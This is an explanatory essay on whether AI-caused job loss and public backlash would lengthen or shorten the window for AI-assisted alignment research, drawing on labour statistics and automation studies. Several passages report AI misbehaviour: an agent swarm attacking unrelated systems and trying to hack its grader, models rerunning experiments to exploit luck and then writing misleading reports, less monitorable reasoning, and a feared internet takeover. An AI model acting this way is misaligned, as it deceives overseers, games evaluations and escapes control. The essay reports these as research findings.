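# Whether economic disruption and public backlash from AI would shorten or lengthen the time for alignment work

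## The period when AI can help solve alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The problem exists because developers train modern AI models on examples and rewards rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training can leave a model with habits nobody wanted, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or cheating on tests used to grade it. These faults are mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but they could cause people to permanently lose control of a system that acts on its own and plans, programs and persuades better than they do.

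Alignment researchers are few, and the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general systems at a given time) are moving fast, so several of these companies plan to have AI do much of the alignment research. The plan suits only the period when AI is good enough at research to help a great deal but too weak to escape or overpower the people in charge of it. During that period, AI could cause economic disruption, such as mass job loss or a market crash. It could also provoke a backlash, meaning organised public opposition through votes, laws, lawsuits, boycotts or protest. It is unclear whether these would leave more or less time for alignment work.

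### Why laboratories want AI to do alignment research

The usual plan is to automate alignment research in stages. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a version in which developers use AI agents to help build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for each new generation of agents. Developers automate more of the research with each generation, and once agents outperform humans at every relevant alignment task, the agents take over primary responsibility for it. OpenAI's former "superalignment" team similarly aimed to build one automated researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

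Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). If AI speeds up the building of new models while people still do alignment research by hand, alignment falls behind. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives keeping pace as the reason for automating safety research.

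### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, explained the plan in general terms in a 2025 essay on "AI for AI safety", using two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use capable AI to build more capable AI, which makes the next round faster. If this goes far enough, it becomes automated AI research, in which AI systems design, test and train better AI systems. In the safety loop, people apply AI that they can already use safely to the problem of handling AI, which makes a more capable system safe to use in the next round. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

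The safety loop works by strengthening three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Alignment research is the largest part of it.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step in AI development carries.
- Capability restraint is the ability of companies and governments to slow or halt AI development when safety requires it.

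AI could help with all of them by running alignment experiments, forecasting dangers, and designing chip-level monitoring that would let rivals check each other's promises to slow down. Carlsmith adds a broader factor, "backdrop capacity", which includes a civilisation's wealth, health, wisdom and quality of institutions. He thinks it affects the risk of losing control too diffusely to be a good target for safety work. However, a shock to the whole economy would damage it directly.

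Carlsmith points out that heavy restraint on AI development also stalls the safety loop, because alignment researchers can then use only the AI that already exists.

The "sweet spot" is the range of AI capability in which two conditions hold:

1. Frontier systems are capable enough to improve the security factors radically, provided that people can get them to do the work.
2. Disempowering humanity is not an option for those systems, given the countermeasures that people have put in place.

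The second condition depends on people as much as on the AI, because better monitoring and tighter computer security widen the sweet spot. Past its upper edge, AI would be able to disempower humanity, and people would be relying on it to choose not to. Alignment research could continue there, but it would be safe only if researchers had already made enough progress on the systems' goals.

Carlsmith allows that the sweet spot may not exist, because an AI able to transform alignment research might already be able to take over. It might also exist but be so narrow that, at the pace AI is advancing, developers pass through it before they can do much with it. They might also fail to draw out the AI's useful abilities during that time.

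### Whether the safety loop is strong enough

Some critics doubt that alignment has a feedback loop as strong as the one in capabilities research. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argued that people can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a failure, while alignment researchers may not get a second attempt. The reader concluded that capabilities research might simply be easier to automate, in which case hard work on automated alignment would not close the gap and society would need laws or norms that slow capabilities down. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed and thought it "very possible" that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

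The automated research could also be bad without anyone noticing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that automating alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave the example of asking an AI whether an analysis is missing a key idea. A person can usually check an idea the AI names, but has nothing to check if the AI says the analysis looks good.

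In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, doing a huge amount of it, and using the results to safely automate the rest, which he calls conceptual research. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He expects alignment experiments and capabilities experiments to be automated together, because running them takes nearly the same skills. Deciding what "aligned" should mean and how to measure it is harder to automate, because there is no verifiable signal of progress.

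If this is right, the safety loop is real but uneven, because AI will supply many experiments well before it can help much in judging which ones matter. The objection then applies most strongly to conceptual work. How serious that is depends on how much of alignment turns out to be conceptual, which nobody knows.

### When the window opens and closes

The alignment window is the period when AI capabilities are in the sweet spot. It opens when AI can greatly speed up alignment research, and it closes when AI could escape or overpower human control despite countermeasures. Slower AI progress makes the window longer because AI takes more time to move through the same range of capabilities.

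The period when AI can help solve alignment starts earlier for experiments than for conceptual work. It may also end at different times for different developers, since some may have stronger safeguards than others.

By December 2026, at least part of the field had entered the period when AI can help solve alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because there was little to do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't.

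Researchers have also tested AI directly on alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI that surpasses them. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

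A later, broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested Claude agents on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip and tried to raise its scores on safety benchmarks without making it less capable. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the humans' ideas at the start did not improve the results.

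This is good evidence that AI can now do alignment research whose results can be measured, but little evidence about whether it can do other kinds. Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, which let them judge whether a fix worked by an objective score rather than a person's opinion.

The end of this period is much harder to predict, but some of the countermeasures that delay it are weakening. People have monitored models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings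 of neural networks, has moved towards near-term safety work, including catching misbehaviour as it happens in training and deployment. If this work succeeds, it would extend the period.

In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Such a takeover would fall short of overpowering humanity, and the forecast comes from one executive's essay arguing for a slowdown. Still, it suggests that the period when AI can help solve alignment could end soon enough for a shock in the next year or two to matter.

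### Two opposed claims about shocks

One claim is that disruption breaks the institutions that alignment work relies on. Little has been written directly about this. Carlsmith says in a footnote that he expects a fast and disruptive transition to advanced AI could do a lot of damage to backdrop capacity, but he doesn't explain how. The ways are easy to infer from what the safety plans require. Research on frontier models needs laboratories that can pay for it. Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, coordination between competitors that will need government support, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It also notes that past arms-control regimes took decades to build their infrastructure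 and trust.

A government facing mass unemployment and unrest would have less attention to give to restraining AI and less trust to draw on. The process of using AI to build more capable AI may be disrupted less, because as AI does more of the research, progress depends less on a calm society and more on chips and electricity. The strongest version of the claim is therefore that disruption would do more harm to the slow human institutions that restrain AI than to the automated research they are supposed to restrain.

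The other claim is that backlash slows capabilities and so gives alignment work more time. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that time is valuable even when AI does most of the alignment work, because AIs doing the research need time too. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies in a race have trouble stopping by themselves, but an angry public could pressure them to. Carlsmith thinks political will "might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world". That will could be turned into actual limits, since frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. On this view, voters who block AI because they fear for their jobs would help alignment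 even if they don't care about it, because they would still be slowing the capabilities loop.

The evidence for this second claim comes mostly from arguments about deliberate slowdowns, which differ from a backlash. Amodei wants companies to keep training models at a controlled pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Angry voters might instead target things that have little to do with frontier research. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. Carlsmith adds that clumsy restraint can polarise people without making anyone safer. It can also create an overhang of unused potential, such as idle chips or untested methods, that allows a sudden jump in capabilities when the restriction ends.

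Both claims could be true of the same event. A crash might delay the training of new models by a year and put half the alignment researchers out of work. A shock can change four things that are worth judging separately: the date the window opens, the date it closes, how much alignment work people and AI do in between, and the ability to stop.

If a shock delays the start and end of this period by the same amount, the period comes later but lasts no longer. AI can already help with experimental alignment work, but a shock could still delay when it becomes useful for conceptual work. This is part of why Carlsmith suggests that restraint in AI development may be worth more during this period than before it.

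The period ends later if capabilities advance more slowly, and earlier if countermeasures weaken, for example because a company short of money cuts its security and monitoring staff. A single shock can both slow capabilities and weaken countermeasures.

The amount of alignment work done in this period depends on people, money and compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems), and on how a laboratory divides these between alignment and capabilities. A longer period with a much smaller alignment effort could easily be worse than a short one. Outsiders have had little means of observing how laboratories divide their resources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes publicly reporting compute allocation, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

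The ability to halt AI development matters most if alignment is still unsolved near the end of the period when AI can help solve it. A backlash could strengthen that ability by giving politicians a reason to act and regulators the power to enforce a halt. It could also weaken that ability by turning AI safety into a partisan cause or driving development to countries with fewer limits. If a shock slowed AI for a year but left no government able to enforce a halt, the loss of that ability would be a serious drawback to weigh against the extra year.

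## How much work AI has displaced so far

Displacement means that people lose jobs, or are never hired, because AI does the work. By December 2026, AI had not caused mass displacement in the United States, which has the most detailed data. However, employers had been hiring fewer young people into the occupations whose work AI does best, and AI is one of several plausible reasons.

No single statistic measures displacement. Economists look at announced layoffs, unemployment and the hiring of young workers. Each of these can mislead.

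### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tracks the job cuts that US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts from January to October 2026, but for only 1,265 in October. The monthly figure jumped to 20,992 in November, 28% of cuts announced that month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). This brought the year's total to 142,393, up 160% on the same months of 2025.

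Swings this large suggest that a few big employers account for much of the count. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and gave AI as one reason. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). The insurer Allstate also cited AI. These announcements show AI becoming a reason for layoffs outside the technology industry, but some of the planned cuts may never happen.

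Challenger records the reasons employers give for job cuts without checking them. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell shareholders that it is becoming more efficient. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labour at Georgia State University, told Newsweek that AI often seems to be "a convenient boogey-man that CEOs use to justify the cuts they want". A company might also lay people off to pay for AI chips and software. Those layoffs would result from the AI boom, but they wouldn't mean AI is doing those people's work.

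Announced job cuts from all causes fell 41%, to 692,510, in the first eleven months of 2026. Total layoffs should be rising if AI were adding many to the usual number. Much of the fall came from government, which had made unusually deep cuts in 2025, but retailers and warehouses also announced far fewer cuts.

The count can also be too low. An employer that lets people leave and gives their work to AI has nothing to announce.

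### Unemployment

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But the unemployment rate fell to 4%. One month's job figures are weak evidence, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) treats changes smaller than about 122,000 as statistically insignificant. The bureau also revises its figures. It had reported a gain of 165,000 jobs for October, but its November release sharply lowered earlier figures, as Sellers noted in *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (2026).

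The unemployment rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, it was 2.6% in October. New weekly claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Even that total was higher than the number of job cuts employers had attributed to AI in eleven months.

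These figures would show mass layoffs within weeks, but they are a poor way to detect jobs that are never created. The bureau counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, are available to start and have looked for a job in the past four weeks (people waiting to be recalled from a layoff need not look). In October this definition left out 6.0 million people who wanted a job. Another 4.8 million had part-time work but wanted full-time work. A graduate who can't find an office job and works in a café counts as employed. The unemployment rate for people with degrees covers only those aged 25 and over, so it excludes most recent graduates.

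### Young workers whom employers don't hire

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of these clients from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how easily language models could automate each occupation's tasks. Bank tellers, bookkeepers and receptionists have relatively high exposure, while construction workers have low exposure.

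Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of displacement across the economy. Total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose about 4%. Employment in exposed occupations has since grown slowly. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that in July 2026 employment was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed.

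The employment gap among young workers opened because employers hired fewer of them, not because of layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people became less likely to leave or lose a job after 2022, and that this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the others they compared. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with a task.

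There are several other possible causes:

- Interest rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the result.
- Remote work may make employers less willing to take on beginners. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that it accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found a link with AI.
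- Employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic compared with other occupations. It has since fallen back by about 30 percentage points, and about 13 of those points only undid the boom.
- Something other than AI may have hurt graduates. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant.

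The education result is the hardest to interpret. AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge universities teach, so the adjustment may be removing part of AI's real effect. It may instead be removing the effect of something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

It is also unclear how well the finding applies to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was about 2 points, and the margin of error included zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also attributes part of the difference to revisions to the survey's population weights.

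Evidence from outside the US is thinner. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, says researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United Kingdom, which makes a purely American cause less likely. But SIEPR dates the effects in both countries from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of November that year, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline.

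AI probably explains some of the gap, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is largest where AI does whole tasks. Nobody has shown how much of the gap AI explains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, so it would be wrong to say that AI has taken 19% of young people's jobs in these occupations.

Hiring that never happens is harder to notice than layoffs. Someone who loses a job knows when it happened and who decided it, and often has colleagues in the same position. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the cause was AI, a hiring freeze or a better candidate. Garekar notes in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (2026) that AI job losses are diffuse, whereas factory closures were concentrated in the industrial Midwest. Public anger may therefore lag well behind the loss of work.

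### Why a recession could make displacement sudden

The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that the US lost routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly-line work, mainly during recessions, and that those jobs did not return in the recoveries. Employers cut the jobs in bursts, although technology had been making them less necessary for many years.

In their outlook for 2027, which Cameron quotes, Goldman Sachs's economists say that an "AI-driven layoff wave" has not yet materialised. They expect little hiring and little firing to continue through 2027, and AI to have a larger effect in later years. But they warn that AI's full consequences "might not become apparent until a recession hits". They say routine employment fell especially sharply in recessions that followed productivity booms, and they think AI might follow the same pattern.

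While sales are growing, a company has little reason to dismiss staff it could do without. Layoffs cost money and hurt morale, reorganising interrupts work, and managers can shrink a team by not replacing people who leave. When sales fall, the company has to reduce its wage bill anyway, and the easiest jobs to cut are those that software can already do. When sales recover, it uses more software instead of rehiring. If many companies do this at once, several years of displacement can happen in a few months.

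Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US rates of hiring and of leaving or losing a job both fell between 2022 and 2026, across all ages and levels of AI exposure. Employers may be keeping people whose work AI could do, or they may just be cautious. The data can't distinguish these explanations, so nobody knows how many jobs a recession would remove.

A sudden improvement in AI could make so many workers replaceable that companies would cut jobs even while the economy was growing.

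### What would count as mass displacement

Mass displacement has no official threshold. One reasonable standard is the 2008 financial crisis, when US unemployment rose from roughly 5% to 10% in about two years. By this standard, mass displacement would mean that AI leaves an extra 5% of the labour force without work they want within about two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the US labour force at 170.7 million in October 2026, so the threshold is about 8.5 million people. The count should include people who have given up looking and those who never found a first job, because the unemployment rate can exclude them.

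The data are far below this. The 142,393 cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026 are less than 2% of the threshold.

The ADP results, which reflect young people whom employers never hired, give a higher upper estimate. People aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of employment in the sample, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups when ChatGPT appeared. Their shortfall is therefore about 0.9% of all jobs. That would be roughly 1.4 million jobs, or about a sixth of the threshold, if the whole country followed the same pattern and AI had caused the whole gap. The true number is probably much lower, because the gap is smaller in national surveys and many of these young people will have found other jobs.

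The US could still cross the threshold quickly, as it did in 2008. An early warning would be experienced workers in AI-exposed occupations losing their jobs faster than other workers. The ADP data showed no sign of this by June 2026, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed, college-educated workers in California.

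## Whether mass job loss comes before automated AI research

Public anger over lost jobs can lengthen the time for alignment work only if it comes before that time runs out. If AI displaces millions of workers while people still do most AI research, voters and politicians can respond before AI is beyond human control. If AI systems take over AI research first, capabilities could advance quickly inside a few laboratories, and the time for alignment work might run out while most people's working lives are much as they are now.

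The length of the gap matters too, because passing a law and setting up an agency to enforce it usually takes years. If mass job loss came only three months before automated AI research, governments would have little time to act on it.

Mass job loss and the automation of AI research are both matters of degree. By the standard suggested above, job loss becomes mass job loss when AI leaves about 8.5 million Americans without work they want. For AI research, the point that matters for how much time alignment work has is when human work no longer limits the pace of progress.

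### The argument that jobs go first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will automate much of the ordinary workforce before it can replace researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the piece.

Erdil and Barnett first argue that formal research contributes little to economic growth. US labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, roughly a fifth, to private and public research and development (R&D). About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. They also estimate that the US spends 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so they expect AI companies to earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating science.

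This shows where the revenue is, but a laboratory may not automate the most lucrative work first. It might automate its own research at a loss to get a better model to sell.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research takes a broader set of skills than people assume. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others involved work such as preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and directing studies.

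The example is less persuasive for AI research, which doesn't require tissue samples. But AI researchers run long projects, operate complicated software and coordinate with colleagues. An AI that could do all of this could probably do many office jobs too. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will replace a large share of the workforce before it can fully take over R&D.

Erdil and Barnett's last argument is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, because they do so by running experiments on chips. They note that the compute for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on experiments. If AI supplied unlimited ideas but no extra chips, progress would soon depend on making more chips. AI could speed that up only by spreading through the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

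They therefore forecast several disruptive waves of automation before AI causes explosive economic growth or rapid medical progress. They expect public opinion to shift profoundly during those waves, and they think automating jobs will take several years or even decades. If they are right, a backlash would have years to build while people could still control AI.

### How much chips could limit AI researchers

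The compute argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% cheaper relative to chips, and a laboratory trying to keep its costs down then uses 0.7% more researchers per chip, the elasticity is 0.7. An elasticity of zero would mean extra researchers are useless without extra chips, just as extra taxi drivers are useless without extra taxis.

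For example, suppose a laboratory's progress depends equally on researchers and on chips for experiments, and AI multiplies the researchers while the number of chips stays the same. If L is the number of researchers as a multiple of today's number and σ is the elasticity, the standard formula for the speed of progress is (½L^p + ½)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ. When σ is exactly 1, the speed is the square root of L. The table gives the speed as a multiple of today's.

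| Researchers | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as many | 4.5 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 5.0 | No limit | No limit |

If the elasticity is 0.7, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make progress only about five times as fast, because they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments. This limit disappears if the elasticity is 1 or more.

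Erdil and Barnett use an elasticity of 0.7 because the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated that value for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They think that with this value, a feedback loop in AI software would stop before efficiency improved tenfold. However, factories are a weak guide to AI research, and Erdil and Barnett admit that the true elasticity could be 1 or higher. Ho and Whitfill, who also wrote for Epoch AI, say the debate rests on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments to settle it.

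Even if a strong bottleneck limited software progress, mass job loss wouldn't necessarily come first. A single year of progress at five times today's speed would bring five years' worth of improvements, which might be enough to use up the time left for alignment work.

### The argument that AI research goes first

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) imagine AI that could replace any remote worker doing research at a leading AI company. They explain that better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. But each new improvement takes more effort, because researchers find the easy ones first.

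In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reduces the dispute to whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. If they do, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, and the cycle can continue until it meets some other limit. If they improve by much less, each round adds less than the one before.

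Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers had grown. In image recognition, for instance, OpenAI found that the best algorithms of 2017 could match 2012 results with an eighteenth of the computing power. Across several fields, Eth and Davidson found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. They conclude that AI able to do all AI research could create far more advanced AI within months, without new chips.

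They accept that a fixed stock of chips limits experiments and that training a new model can take months. But better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips would support more and more experiments. The table above leaves this out, so it may overstate the bottleneck.

Another objection is that some algorithms help only in very large training runs, which a lab short of chips can't repeat often. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for such an explosion, but thinks the effect is small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would test this.

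All this is about what happens once AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher. It doesn't show that this will happen before AI displaces millions of other workers. The reasons to expect that order come from how laboratories work.

80,000 Hours suggests that AI research might be easier to automate than many other jobs because the work is entirely digital, its results are relatively easy to measure, no regulations prevent it, and it is the work that people at AI companies understand best. AI companies can also use a new model before they release it, while a bank or hospital has to buy the model, test it and reorganise its work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and that automating other jobs is useful for now mainly for raising money.

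Anthropic likewise expects that even if AI research were fully automated, slower processes such as elections and drug trials would set the pace of change for most people. 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which a company runs vast numbers of AI researchers while daily life looks much the same and technology has caused no significant unemployment.

Software development makes the two orders harder to separate. A model that can write most of an AI lab's code can also write code for everyone else, so progress towards automated AI research may displace some programmers early. This could anger people, but programmers are a small part of the workforce.

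Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research vary widely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Thomas Kwa's simple model predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to a summary in the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

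### What tests showed by December 2026

Anthropic reports large gains by its models on tasks that software can score. In one regular test, Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The best Claude model made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

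Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent guessed that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR (2026) mentions another survey with an estimate of about two times, and says both were reported with strong caveats. It adds that many tests use toy problems, which an AI might solve without being able to improve a frontier laboratory's highly tuned algorithms.

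Claude's judgement lags behind its technical skill. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher was about to go down an unhelpful path and asked Claude what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% for the best model in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

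The best outside evidence on whether these gains speed up the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

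METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

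If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Assuming that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, with an elasticity of 1, researchers' labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten times because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster.

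Her estimate depends on the elasticity, and we can't infer the elasticity from the doubling. If it were 0.7, with labour and compute equally important, the speed-up in algorithms would be capped at about five times. A speed-up of two or three times is still below that cap, so the data so far would look much the same whether progress is going to keep accelerating or soon level off.

In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether AI caused the speed-up, noting that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024. That was when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak to explain that jump, and Anthropic's jump in late 2025 might just be the same change arriving later. Epoch AI similarly found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability sped up around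 the time reasoning models appeared. This is a serious alternative explanation, but it doesn't obviously account for the redacted evidence that METR says it used.

A similar dispute concerns OpenAI. Laboratories first train a model to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this loss for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that across 13 models the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

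The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the sudden fall in loss could come from OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining and applying two years of human research at once. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's models improved unusually fast in 2026, but weak evidence that automated AI research was the reason.

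AI did much worse on a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The models had never seen the published method, and each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. After an adjustment for its slow training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

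Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would make their methods look better, and then wrote misleading reports. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably been trained on the original paper, scored higher by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but it still fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although they say progress has been exceptionally fast.

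AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. In many earlier tests, agents made progress where success was easy to verify, but those tests covered only narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about open-ended research.

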